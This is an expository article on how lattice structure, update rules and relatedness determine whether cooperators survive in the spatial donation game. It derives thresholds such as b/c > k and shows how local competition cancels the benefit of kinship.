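# How neighbourhoods and relatedness help cooperation survive in the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice

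## The game, the lattice and the meanings of relatedness

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a model of how cooperation spreads or dies out among players who deal only with their neighbours. Each player occupies one cell of a grid, either cooperates or defects with all its neighbours, and occasionally copies one of them, usually one that earns more. Biologists use the model to study altruism in organisms that stay near their birthplace, and physicists study it as a system with phase transitions. The main question is how much cooperation can cost, relative to its benefit, before cooperators disappear. Published answers range from about 2 per cent of the benefit to at least 50 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how players copy one another, whether neighbours share their earnings, and which ratio the researchers report.

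### The donation game

The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players meet once. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The table shows what the player on the left earns, with numbers for b = 3 and c = 1.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
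| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always saves the cost of 1, going from 2 to 3 against a cooperator and from −1 to 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

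The equal saving in both columns is special to the donation game. Taylor and Nowak (2007) explain in *Transforming the Dilemma* that in the general prisoner's dilemma, the gain from defecting can depend on what the other player does, and that in some models cooperators and defectors can then coexist even without spatial structure. In the donation game, the two types cannot coexist when players meet at random, so if they coexist on a grid, the grid is responsible.

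### Two ratios with one name

Apart from the choice of units, only the relative size of cost and benefit matters, so researchers usually describe the game by a single number, though not always the same one. The cost-to-benefit ratio c/b lies between 0 and 1 when the game is a dilemma. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, prefer it to b/c partly because it is bounded. The net ratio r = c/(b − c) is the cost divided by the net gain from mutual cooperation. Wu and Yang (2018), in *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors*, use it so that they can set the payoff to 1 for mutual cooperation, 1 + r for defecting against a cooperator and −r for cooperating with a defector.

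Wu and Yang also call r a "cost-to-benefit ratio", but it is the ratio of the cost to the net benefit, b − c, so c/b = r/(1 + r). When r = 1, the benefit is twice the cost, not equal to it, and two cooperators still each keep half of the benefit they receive.

| Net ratio r | Cost-to-benefit ratio c/b | Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.46 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

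The three values of r come from Wu and Yang's simulations, in which neighbours share none, 40 per cent or 60 per cent of their payoffs. If a claim that cooperation survives at a ratio "up to one" rests on those simulations, it means that cooperation survives when the cost is up to half the benefit.

As the cost approaches the benefit, r grows without limit. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that, with b set to 1, the joint payoff of a pair is proportional to 1 − c, so it vanishes as c approaches 1 and cooperation becomes a pure transfer from one player to the other. A population of cooperators is then no better off than a population of defectors.

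The letter r also has more than one meaning. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, use it for c/b, as Wang and colleagues do, while biologists traditionally use it for genetic relatedness. Below, r is always the net ratio and ρ is relatedness.

### A population without neighbourhoods

In a well-mixed population, any two individuals are equally likely to meet. If a share x of a very large population cooperates, every player meets a cooperator with probability x and expects a benefit of bx. A defector keeps all of it, while a cooperator loses c by cooperating and is left with bx − c. The average net benefit across the population is (b − c)x.

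The standard model of selection in this setting, the replicator equation, makes each strategy grow at a rate equal to the gap between its own payoff and the population average. For cooperators the gap is (bx − c) − (b − c)x, which simplifies to −c(1 − x). Their share therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

This is negative whenever both types are present and c is above zero. The benefit cancels out of the equation because defectors receive it as often as cooperators do, so increasing it gives cooperators no advantage here.

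A lower cost slows the loss of cooperators but does not prevent it. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e^(−ct) over time t, so with c = 1 the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 0.7 per cent in five units of time. With c = 0.1 the same decline takes fifty units. When b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff falls from 1 towards 0 as cooperators disappear.

Cooperators do slightly worse still in a finite population, because a cooperator cannot receive its own help and so has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the shortfall in a cooperator's payoff as c + b/(N − 1) in a population of N, whatever the mix of strategies. For 100 players with b = 3 and c = 1, the shortfall is 1.03.

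To survive, cooperators need to receive help more often than the average member of the population. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, treat this as the essential feature of any mechanism that promotes cooperation. A lattice can meet this need because copies of a strategy end up next to one another.

### The lattice

The usual lattice is a square grid on which each player has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west, called the von Neumann neighbourhood. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so nobody sits on a border. Adding the four diagonal cells gives the eight-cell Moore neighbourhood. Results for "eight neighbours" are not always comparable. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) points out that each player also played against itself in the 1992 simulations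 by Martin Nowak and Robert May that started this line of research. This helps cooperators, because they receive their own benefit.

A player with k neighbours plays the game with each of them. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 4 again, a lone cooperator among defectors earns −4 while each defector beside it earns 3, so the cooperator is likely to vanish. If a straight front separates a large block of cooperators from a large block of defectors, cooperators on the front have three cooperating neighbours and earn 5, while the defectors facing them earn only 3. Cooperators deeper inside their block earn 8.

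This advantage is fragile, because a single defector inside the block collects from all four neighbours and earns 12, while each cooperator beside it earns 5. On a straight front, cooperators out-earn defectors whenever 3b − 4c exceeds b, which means whenever c/b is below one half. But fronts do not stay straight when copying is partly random, and in simulations without sharing, cooperators die out at far lower values of c/b.

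### Update rules

Payoffs matter only through the update rule, which determines how strategies pass from player to player. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, sorts imitation rules by whom a player copies and with what probability. Most results on the donation game come from four rules.

- Under pairwise imitation, a player picks one neighbour at random, compares payoffs and may copy it. Hauert and Szabó set the probability of copying at 1/(1 + e^(−d/K)), where d is how much more the neighbour earns and K is the level of noise. With K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour that earns 0.1 more with probability 0.73, and one that earns 0.1 less with probability 0.27. Wu and Yang's players never copy a neighbour that earns less.
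- Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* offers a reading in terms of learning: a random player decides to revise its strategy and chooses among those of its neighbours, favouring the successful ones.
- Under the "imitation" rule of Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, a random player either keeps its own strategy or takes a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness. The player's own success counts here, which is the difference from death–birth updating.
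- Under birth–death updating, an individual reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a neighbour at random.

Payoffs can affect survival instead of reproduction. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* covers versions of the birth and death rules in which a low payoff makes an individual more likely to die, but payoffs don't affect which individual reproduces. Researchers can also update all players at once or one at a time.

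Two simulations with the same rule may differ in how strongly payoffs influence copying. Hauert and Szabó add up a player's four payoffs, whereas Wang and colleagues average them, and both set the noise, K, to 0.1. Summing makes the payoff differences between neighbours four times as large, so the same noise obscures them much less.

### Two kinds of threshold

Researchers usually use simulations to find the cost at which cooperators go extinct. They fill a grid with a random mixture of cooperators and defectors, let it run until the share of cooperators settles, and repeat this at higher and higher costs. With pairwise imitation and K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó find that cooperators survive up to a c/b of about 0.021. Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so every finite grid eventually becomes uniform, and a small one may lose its cooperators by chance. Accurate measurements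 close to the threshold require grids more than 1,000 cells on a side and over a million rounds of updating.

Mathematical work more often starts with a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors and asks how likely cooperation is to take over the whole population. If payoffs made no difference, the probability would be 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues count selection as favouring cooperation when the probability is higher than that. This standard is modest, since in a population of 100 a 1.2 per cent chance of taking over is enough to meet it.

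These calculations also assume weak selection, meaning that the game changes reproductive success only slightly. Ohtsuki and colleagues define fitness as 1 − w + wP, where P is the payoff and w is close to zero. With w = 0.01, a cooperator earning 5 and a defector earning 3 have fitnesses of 1.04 and 1.02. The argument for this assumption is that the game is only one of many things that affect an individual's success. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) uses an exponential formula for fitness but also assumes weak selection.

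The two thresholds can differ and both be correct. At the same c/b, a rare cooperator may be slightly more likely than chance to take over when payoffs barely matter, while a mixed population loses all its cooperators when payoffs matter a great deal. Survival in a simulation also doesn't imply success, since cooperators are a tiny minority just below the extinction threshold.

### What "relatedness" can mean

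Relatedness originally referred to common descent. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, measured it as the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are copies inherited from a shared ancestor. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Later work often measures genetic similarity against the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* writes relatedness as (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the probability that two partners carry the same version of a gene and Q̄ is the probability that two random members of the population do. Partners who match 60 per cent of the time in a population where random pairs match half the time have a relatedness of 0.2. The correction matters on a grid because, where nearly everyone cooperates, random pairs nearly always match, just as neighbours do.

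Assortment is the tendency of individuals to interact with their own type, for whatever reason. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, works through a model by Alan Grafen in which each individual has a fraction ρ of its interactions with its own type and the rest with random members of the population. A cooperator then expects ρb + (1 − ρ)bx − c and a defector expects (1 − ρ)bx. The difference is ρb − c, so cooperators do better at every x if ρb > c. This calculation doesn't depend on ancestry, and *Principles of cooperation across systems* applies the same reasoning to cooperators of different species.

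An individual has a stake in another if it does well when the other does well. *Cooperating to show that you care* traces such stakes to kinship, long-term mating, lasting partnerships and benefits that one party produces as a by-product of looking after itself. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* gives the example of two people who must work together for their livelihood. If a helper gets back a fraction s of the benefit b it gives, helping leaves it better off when sb exceeds c. Wu and Yang's "relatedness" is a stake in this sense, because neighbours in their model share payoffs whether or not they have a strategy or an ancestor in common.

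The condition for kin is Hamilton's rule: selection favours helping when

ρb > c,

or equivalently when c/b is less than ρ. With b = 3 and c = 1, relatedness has to exceed one third, so help for full siblings passes and help for half-siblings fails.

The meanings of relatedness are easy to confuse because their algebra is so similar. Nowak also presents a method due to the biologist John Maynard Smith, which leaves meetings random and adds ρ times the partner's payoff to a player's own. The advantage of cooperating is again ρb − c, even though this method changes what counts as a player's payoff and Grafen's model changes who meets whom. The two are separate on a lattice, because local copying makes neighbours alike without any further assumption, whereas players have a stake in their neighbours' payoffs only if the modeller adds one.

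*The inclusive fitness controversy* warns that different versions of Hamilton's rule give cost, benefit and relatedness different meanings. The most general version obtains all three by statistical regression and is close to a tautology. For the rule to be able to fail a test on a lattice, its terms have to be defined beforehand, for example by taking the benefit b and the cost c to be the payments in the game.

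Hamilton already expected limited movement to matter. He called a population "viscous" when individuals stay near their birthplace and so live among relatives, and he expected giving to be most developed in such species. Doebeli and Hauert turn this into a figure for the lattice. While cooperators are rare, each has on average about one other cooperator among its k neighbours. It collects b and pays kc, and the defectors, surrounded mostly by other defectors, earn about nothing. Cooperators should therefore spread if b exceeds kc, which is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1/k. For four neighbours the highest cost is a c/b of 1/4, and for eight it is 1/8. (Doebeli and Hauert convert the figure for four neighbours to a net ratio of 0.2, but this is a slip: when b = 4c, the net ratio is 1/3.)

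Ohtsuki and colleagues express a similar intuition when they write that the fewer friends I have, "the more strongly my fate is bound to theirs". This suggests that players have a stake in their neighbours' success, but the players in their model share no payoffs and are tied only by the local spread of strategies. The intuition also leaves out local competition, in which a cooperator and the neighbours it helps are rivals for the same sites.

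## Exact results on the number of neighbours and the update rule

Doebeli and Hauert estimate that cooperators spread when b exceeds kc. This estimate includes the help a cooperator receives but leaves out competition between neighbours. It is still right for large populations with death–birth updating. With birth–death updating or pairwise imitation, however, this competition cancels the whole advantage of living in clusters when selection is weak.

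### The rule for death–birth updating

Ohtsuki and colleagues studied populations on graphs, which are networks of sites with links between neighbours. A lattice is a graph on which every site has the same number of links, k. They found in 2006 that when selection is weak and the population is much larger than k, a lone cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if

b/c > k.

Under the same condition, a lone defector among cooperators has a worse than 1/N chance.

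To see why the rule holds, suppose a player has just died, and a cooperator and a defector next to the empty site compete to fill it. The dead player gave both the same benefit, so any difference in the benefits they received comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. Because strategies spread locally, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector has. For example, if each player has four neighbours and half the population cooperates, the cooperator has two cooperators among its three other neighbours and the defector has one. Leaving aside what the dead player gave them, the cooperator earns 2b − 4c and the defector earns b, so the cooperator is ahead if b is greater than 4c. More neighbours make cooperation harder because the cost of cooperating grows with k, while the benefit of one extra cooperating neighbour stays the same.

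The figure of one extra cooperator came from an approximation. A large grid has too many possible arrangements to follow individually, so in 2006 Ohtsuki and colleagues tracked only how often pairs of neighbours match and inferred the rest from the pairs. They note in their supplement that this pair approximation properly applies to an infinite tree, where no path loops back to its start. A square grid has many loops, the shortest of which passes through four cells. The researchers also assumed that the overall share of cooperators changes smoothly and slowly while local clusters settle quickly.

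To check the result, they simulated populations of 100 and 500 on rings, lattices and several kinds of random network, with a selection strength w of 0.01 and a million runs for each setting. The rule held well, although b/c had to be somewhat higher than k, especially in the smaller population. They also compared it with an earlier model by van Baalen and Rand, in which some sites are empty and rare cooperators begin to spread when b/c exceeds k²/(k − 1), or 5.3 for four neighbours. That model describes only the early spread of cooperators, whereas their chance of taking over depends on everything that happens until the last defector dies.

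A few years later, Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the rule by treating the game as a small disturbance of the voter model, a well-understood process in which players copy random neighbours without regard to payoffs. The proof covers every connected graph on which all players have the same number of neighbours, with or without loops, and any initial number of cooperators placed at random. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, then found the exact weak-selection condition for all graphs, including those where players differ in the number and strength of their links. Their method yields the rule in a few lines.

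### Tracing players back to a common ancestor

Under death–birth updating, a player's rivals are the other neighbours of the site that has fallen vacant. To find one, take a step from the player to the vacant site and a second step from there to a random neighbour. Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more, on average over the whole process, than the player at the end of such a two-step walk. (Sometimes the walk leads back to the cooperator itself, and then there is no difference in earnings.)

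Weak selection makes these averages easy to calculate, because payoffs barely affect who copies whom. We only need to know how often players at various distances have the same strategy when copying is random. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so a line of descent traced backwards is a random walk on the lattice. The walks from two players meet at their most recent common ancestor.

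Take two players at the two ends of a random n-step walk, and let t_n be the average number of moves, by either line, before their lines meet. Allen and colleagues prove that if a single mutant appears in a population and the process runs until one strategy has taken over, t_n is also the expected number of updates during which the two players have different strategies. If the process lasts T updates on average, they have the same strategy for an average of T − t_n updates.

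The payoffs follow. A cooperator pays c throughout and receives b from a neighbour while that neighbour also cooperates, which gives −cT + b(T − t₁). The player two steps away pays c while it cooperates and receives help from its own neighbours, which are three steps from the original cooperator. Its total is −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃). The cooperator does better if

−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃),

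and since T cancels, this simplifies to

−c t₂ + b(t₃ − t₁) > 0.

The remaining task is to find the three meeting times for a lattice of N players. Imagine two walkers on the same site, one of which, chosen at random, moves at each step. There are N² possible pairs of positions, and in N of these the walkers are together. They therefore spend a fraction 1/N of the time together, and the average gap between meetings is N moves. The first move after a meeting leaves them on neighbouring sites with N − 1 moves to go, so

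t₁ = N − 1.

Another move turns the two neighbours into the ends of a two-step walk, so

t₂ = N − 2.

The third time needs a correction. A two-step walk returns to its starting point with probability 1/k, in which case the walkers have already met, and a further step begins a new gap of N moves. Subtracting one more move and adding N moves in a fraction 1/k of cases gives

t₃ = N − 3 + N/k.

The shape of the lattice enters only through the chance of returning in two steps, which is 1/k on any lattice. Triangles of mutual neighbours, which exist on the eight-neighbour grid but not on the four-neighbour one, affect only returns in three steps and so make no difference. With these values the condition becomes b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), or

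b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

On a 10-by-10 grid with four neighbours, the meeting times are 99, 98 and 122. The condition is then 23b > 98c, so b/c must exceed 4.26, or equivalently c/b must be below 0.235. With 500 players the threshold b/c is 4.05, and it approaches 4 as the grid grows. On a 3-by-3 grid it is 28, and if the population is no larger than 2k, no benefit is high enough to meet the condition. This includes the well-mixed population, where everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. Chen's formula is equivalent, and Taylor, Day and Wild had earlier used inclusive fitness to derive the same threshold for highly symmetric graphs.

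Even above the threshold, a lone cooperator is unlikely to take over. On the 10-by-10 grid with b = 5 and c = 1, when players average their payoffs over their neighbours and selection has a strength of 0.01, its chance is about 1.09 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without selection. With b = 4, the chance is about 0.97 per cent.

The starting arrangement of cooperators has only a small effect on the threshold. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) derives an exact threshold for every arrangement by comparing the chance that n cooperators take over with n/N. On the 10-by-10 grid, the threshold is 4.23 for two adjacent cooperators and 4.07 when cooperators fill half the grid in a single band. The arrangement can matter much more in very small populations. On some graphs, selection can't favour a lone cooperator at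 any benefit but can favour certain groups of cooperators. As the population grows, the threshold approaches k for every arrangement.

### Competing with the players one helps

Under birth–death updating, a cooperator competes with its immediate neighbours, since a neighbour with a high payoff is likely to send offspring to its site. The relevant comparison is with a player one step away, whose own neighbours are two steps away. Replacing t₂ by t₁ and t₃ by t₂ in the condition gives

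−c t₁ + b(t₂ − t₁) > 0.

Since t₂ is one less than t₁, this means −(N − 1)c − b > 0, which is impossible when b and c are positive. Dividing by N − 1 gives a shortfall of c + b/(N − 1), the same disadvantage a cooperator has in a finite well-mixed population. The lattice therefore gives cooperators no advantage over a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends this result to every graph where the total weight of links is the same for every player, and Chen and colleagues show that it holds for any starting arrangement when all players have the same number of neighbours.

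The earlier example shows why clustering doesn't help. Suppose each individual has four neighbours and half of the population cooperates, and consider an adjacent cooperator and defector. The cooperator has two cooperators among its other three neighbours, while the defector has one. But the defector also receives help from the adjacent cooperator, so both receive 2b, and only the cooperator pays 4c. Under death–birth updating, the two rivals are both neighbours of a vacant site, and on the four-neighbour grid they are never adjacent to each other, so a cooperator never directly helps its rival.

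Pairwise imitation leads to the same contest between neighbours, because a player compares its payoff with that of the neighbour it may copy. Under the rule that Hauert and Szabó use, with so much noise that payoffs hardly matter, the probability of copying is approximately one half plus a small term proportional to the difference in payoffs. Without that term, players copy random neighbours as in the calculation above, but half as often, so the meeting times stay the same. The condition is again −(N − 1)c − b > 0, so selection opposes cooperation at every positive cost.

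Hauert and Szabó nevertheless find that cooperators survive with this rule up to a c/b of about 0.021. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies only when payoffs have a slight effect on copying. Hauert and Szabó use a noise level of 0.1, which makes selection strong, so a player almost always copies a neighbour that earns 1 more.

The "imitation" rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues falls between these extremes, because the player who revises its strategy can also keep it. The neighbours compete with one another for the site, which can favour cooperation, but they also compete with the player already there, and that competition cannot favour cooperation. This raises the threshold for b/c from k to k + 2. Chen also proved this result and gave the correction for finite populations.

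| Update rule | Condition in a large population | Highest c/b, four neighbours | Highest c/b, eight neighbours | Highest c/b, four neighbours and 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | b/c > k | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.235 |
| Imitation, including one's own strategy | b/c > k + 2 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0.153 |
| Birth–death | never | none | none | none |
| Pairwise imitation | never | none | none | none |

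In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) call this sensitivity "especially troubling", because real populations do not alternate strictly between one birth and one death. Modellers impose that order for convenience, and whether cooperation survives should not depend on it.

However, *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* uses rules in which payoffs affect survival to show that the order of birth and death does not by itself determine whether selection can favour cooperation. If a random individual first reproduces and its neighbours then compete to avoid being replaced, the threshold is again k. If an individual first dies, more probably when its payoff is low, and a random neighbour then fills the gap, selection never favours cooperation. Selection can favour cooperation only when one site is first chosen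 at random and the neighbours of that site then compete.

The same paper extends the argument to benefits that travel further, such as useful chemicals that microbes release into their surroundings. In the model, each unit of benefit spreads from site to site by a random walk, and some of it returns to the producer. In a large population with birth–death updating, selection favours production only if the producer gets back more than it loses by producing. With death–birth updating, the part that reaches one randomly chosen neighbour is added to what the producer gets back. Benefits that spread further do not affect the condition, because they help the producer's rivals as much as its relatives.

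### Separate neighbourhoods and unequal ties

So far, the players one helps and the players one competes with have come from the same set of neighbours. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, separated the two. In their model each player plays the game with h neighbours, competes for sites within a neighbourhood of g, and has l neighbours of both kinds. With death–birth updating, weak selection and a large population, selection favours cooperation if

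b/c > hg/l.

When the two neighbourhoods are identical, h, g and l all equal k and the condition is b/c > k. The threshold doubles from 4 to 8 if players help eight neighbours but strategies spread only among the nearest four, or if players help four and strategies spread among eight. It is also 8 for two neighbourhoods of four that share only two members, and if they share none, selection never favours cooperation. For imitation the condition is b/c > h(g + 2)/l, which is not symmetric in h and g, so b/c must exceed 12 when players help eight neighbours and copy four, but only 10 when they help four and copy eight.

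This result came from pair approximation on random graphs, but the random-walk method confirms it for large lattices. The probability 1/k that a walk returns in two steps is replaced by l/(hg), the probability that a random step to someone a player helps, followed by a random copying step, leads back to the start. For N players, the threshold becomes (N − 2)/(Nl/(hg) − 2). For example, when strategies spread only to the nearest four neighbours, help between diagonal neighbours gives a cooperator no advantage. Diagonal neighbours resemble a cooperator more than strangers do, so the cooperator often receives help from them, but its rivals two steps away receive help from their own diagonal neighbours about as often.

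The simulations in the 2007 paper used a stronger w of 0.1, with 3,000 random graphs and 15 million runs for each setting. Cooperators needed a c/b lower than predicted by about 0.018 in populations of 100 and 0.0035 in populations of 500. The finite-size formula accounts for these gaps, giving 0.018 and 0.0035 when hg/l is 8.

Neighbours can also differ in importance. Suppose each player has one close partner, with a tie of strength w, and m other neighbours with ties of strength 1, where the strength of a tie determines both how much two players interact and how often one replaces the other. Allen and colleagues find that in a large population the threshold b/c is

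(w + m)²/(w² + m).

With four neighbours, m is 3, and equal ties give the usual threshold of 4. If the close tie is three times as strong as the others, the threshold falls to 3, and if it is ten times as strong, to 1.64. As w grows, the threshold approaches 1, so selection favours cooperation at almost any cost below the benefit. Players share no payoffs in this model, so this result comes from population structure alone, but it requires the population to consist of nearly isolated pairs.

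The b/c needed for cooperation depends on the effective number of neighbours, and on irregular networks the average number can be a poor guide. Allen and colleagues computed exact thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 players. In 71 per cent of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was high enough, and the required b/c was always higher than the average number of neighbours. Yet graphs with the same average often had very different thresholds. A star, in which one hub connects to every other player, can't support cooperation at all, but two large stars linked at their hubs support it when b/c exceeds 2.5.

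Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, found that removing a single link lowers the threshold for cooperation in most cases, while adding one tends to raise it.

### Stronger selection and uneven surroundings

The meeting times describe clusters that arise from random copying. Under weak selection, payoffs change the odds between rivals but not the size or shape of these clusters. When payoffs matter more, they also determine which clusters grow and how the fronts between cooperators and defectors move, and the calculation omits these effects. A general replacement for it is unlikely because, according to a proof cited by Allen and colleagues, no efficient method can determine the outcome on every graph at every strength of selection unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

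Allen and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of four kinds of irregular network with 100 players each. They set the cost of cooperating at 2.5 per cent of baseline fitness, which matches a measured cost of cooperation in yeast, and the predicted thresholds were highly accurate. The simulations with w = 0.1 also agreed with the theory once population size was taken into account. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that in the donation game w has to be small but w multiplied by the population size does not, so the rule can be used for large populations. These tests used much weaker selection than Hauert and Szabó's simulations, and different update rules.

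Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, relaxed the assumption that a cooperative act is equally valuable everywhere. They divided rings and square grids into equal numbers of rich and poor sites, with cooperators on rich sites providing a larger benefit at the same cost. With death–birth updating and weak selection, the threshold does not change if b stands for the average benefit. This is because the lattice's symmetry makes every site equivalent under random copying, so each site's benefit has the same weight in the condition, however the rich and poor sites are arranged.

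The arrangement of rich and poor sites does affect a lone cooperator's chance of taking over when selection is slightly stronger. With the greatest possible contrast, where poor sites provide no benefit, separating rich and poor sites into large blocks on the square grid raised this chance by about 4 per cent relative to a uniform grid. Alternating them like the squares of a checkerboard lowered it by about 5 per cent.

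The effect on timing was much larger. Kargaran and colleagues started populations with 10 per cent cooperators, followed them for up to a billion steps, and averaged over the runs in which cooperation persisted. On checkerboards, cooperators quickly took over once the average b/c was high enough. With separate blocks of rich and poor sites, the population often remained mixed until the end of the simulation. On rings, about half of the players were still defectors in some cases with an average benefit 8 to 16 times the cost, although the weak-selection threshold for a ring is only 2.

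## Kin selection on a lattice: relatedness and local competition

The random walks behind the rule b/c > k trace neighbours back to their common ancestors, so the rule must involve kinship. Biologists have debated since 1964 whether staying near one's birthplace is enough to make helping one's neighbours worthwhile. Hamilton expected that it often would be enough. In the simplest models, staying nearby makes no difference, because the relatives who gain from help displace other relatives. Kinship favours cooperation on a lattice only if those who gain from help are more closely related to the helper than those who lose by it.

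### Hamilton's case for helping neighbours

Hamilton's argument doesn't require animals or plants to recognise their relatives. If offspring settle close to their parents, an individual's neighbours are on average its kin, and help for whoever is nearby goes mostly to relatives. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, gives the example of mutual grooming in flocks of birds and troops of monkeys. Grooming takes very little effort and rids the other animal of parasites it cannot reach, so even a low average relatedness within the group would be enough to favour it. He adds that an individual that neither gains nor loses by helping all its neighbours would gain if it could pick out its close relatives, or if it were more generous near home.

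In the first part of the work, Hamilton also considers a complication, in which populations are divided into batches, each with a fixed amount of room for reproduction. The fitter types then partly compete with one another, which slows selection, by as much as half when individuals compete in pairs. In 1964 he described this as changing the speed of selection but not its direction. By 1971 he was more pessimistic, and wrote that a model without long-range migration or expansion from thriving areas is "rather hostile to altruism".

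### An exact cancellation

The first clear evidence of how strongly local competition works against altruism came from a computer simulation by Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) describes the simulation, in which females on a grid helped their neighbours and had offspring that could settle nearby. Selection on altruism was the same as in a well-mixed population, however far the offspring moved.

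Taylor then proved the same result for a population divided into patches. Each patch has n breeding females, who reproduce asexually. An altruist gives up c offspring of her own so that the females on her patch, including herself, have b more offspring between them. Each young female stays on the patch with probability p and otherwise moves to a distant patch where she has no relatives. The mothers die, and the young on each patch compete for its n breeding places.

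Let ρ be a mother's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, her own included. An altruistic act costs her c offspring, to whom she is related by 1, and adds b offspring, to whom she is related by ρ on average. It also makes the patch more crowded. Of the b − c additional young, a share p stay and take places from others. A share p of those others were also born on the patch, and she is related to them by ρ. The total effect is

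−c + bρ − p²(b − c)ρ.

The first two terms are Hamilton's rule as people usually apply it. Whether the third term outweighs the gain depends on ρ, which itself depends on how many young stay. Two offspring on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. If they don't, their mothers were both born on the patch with probability p², and are then related by ρ. This gives

ρ = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)p²ρ.

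Substituting this into the total makes both p and ρ drop out, and altruism spreads only if

b/n > c.

An altruist should help only if her own share of the benefit, b/n, exceeds her cost, c. With four females on each patch, relatedness is 0.64 if 90 per cent of the young stay and 0.31 if half of them stay. Hamilton's rule without the crowding term would allow c/b to be as high as the relatedness, but with that term the limit is 0.25 in both cases.

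Taylor extended the result to a lattice in a second paper from the same year, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*. He imagined an annual plant on every site, with seeds that land on nearby sites and compete to grow there. Neighbouring plants are related because they share ancestors, and they compete because their seeds land in the same places. If the lattice is uniform and always full, relatedness and competition balance exactly for any pattern of seed dispersal. A plant's effects on the reproduction of others then cancel out, and it should compete with its neighbours as hard as it would with strangers. Scattering seeds more widely doesn't change this, because it reduces the competition a plant's relatives face but also makes its neighbours less closely related to it.

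### Counting every winner and loser

In these models the whole population dies and is replaced at once, whereas most mathematical work on graphs replaces one individual at a time. *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007) works out the balance between relatedness and local competition when individuals are replaced one at a time. It adds up the effects of a cooperative act on everyone's reproduction, weighting each by relatedness to the cooperator. Biologists call this sum the inclusive-fitness effect. Because the population size is fixed, any gain to one individual is a loss to another. The calculation applies to graphs that look the same from every site and still look the same if any two sites trade places, including a lattice whose opposite edges are joined.

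In a population of N with birth–death updating, the inclusive-fitness effect is proportional to

−b − c(N − 1),

which is negative for any positive b and c. With death–birth updating and k neighbours it is proportional to

b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2),

which is positive when b/c is above the finite-size threshold that the meeting times of random walks also produce.

The difference between the two update rules comes from how relatedness varies between neighbours. Each individual inherited its strategy from a neighbour, so in a large population, any individual other than the cooperator is as closely related to the cooperator as that individual's neighbours are on average. The cooperator is the exception, since its relatedness to itself is 1 and its relatedness to its neighbours is lower by an amount δ.

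Under birth–death updating, a neighbour that receives help has more offspring, and these replace the neighbour's own neighbours. The losers are on average as closely related to the cooperator as the winner is, so the benefit has no net effect. The cost does have one. The cooperator has fewer offspring, and its neighbours gain by being replaced less often, but they are less closely related to the cooperator than it is to itself. The net loss is cδ. (In a finite population the recipient's neighbours, who include the cooperator, are slightly more closely related to the cooperator than the recipient is. This is where the extra −b comes from.)

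Under death–birth updating, help makes a difference when one of the recipient's neighbours dies, and the losers are the vacant site's other neighbours. Usually these are, on average, as closely related to the cooperator as the dead individual was. But in one of every k cases the dead individual is the cooperator itself, and its relatedness to those competing for its site is lower by δ than its relatedness to itself. Averaged over all cases, the losers' relatedness to the cooperator is therefore lower than the recipient's by δ/k. The benefit is therefore worth bδ/k, while the cost is still cδ, so cooperation spreads if b/c exceeds k.

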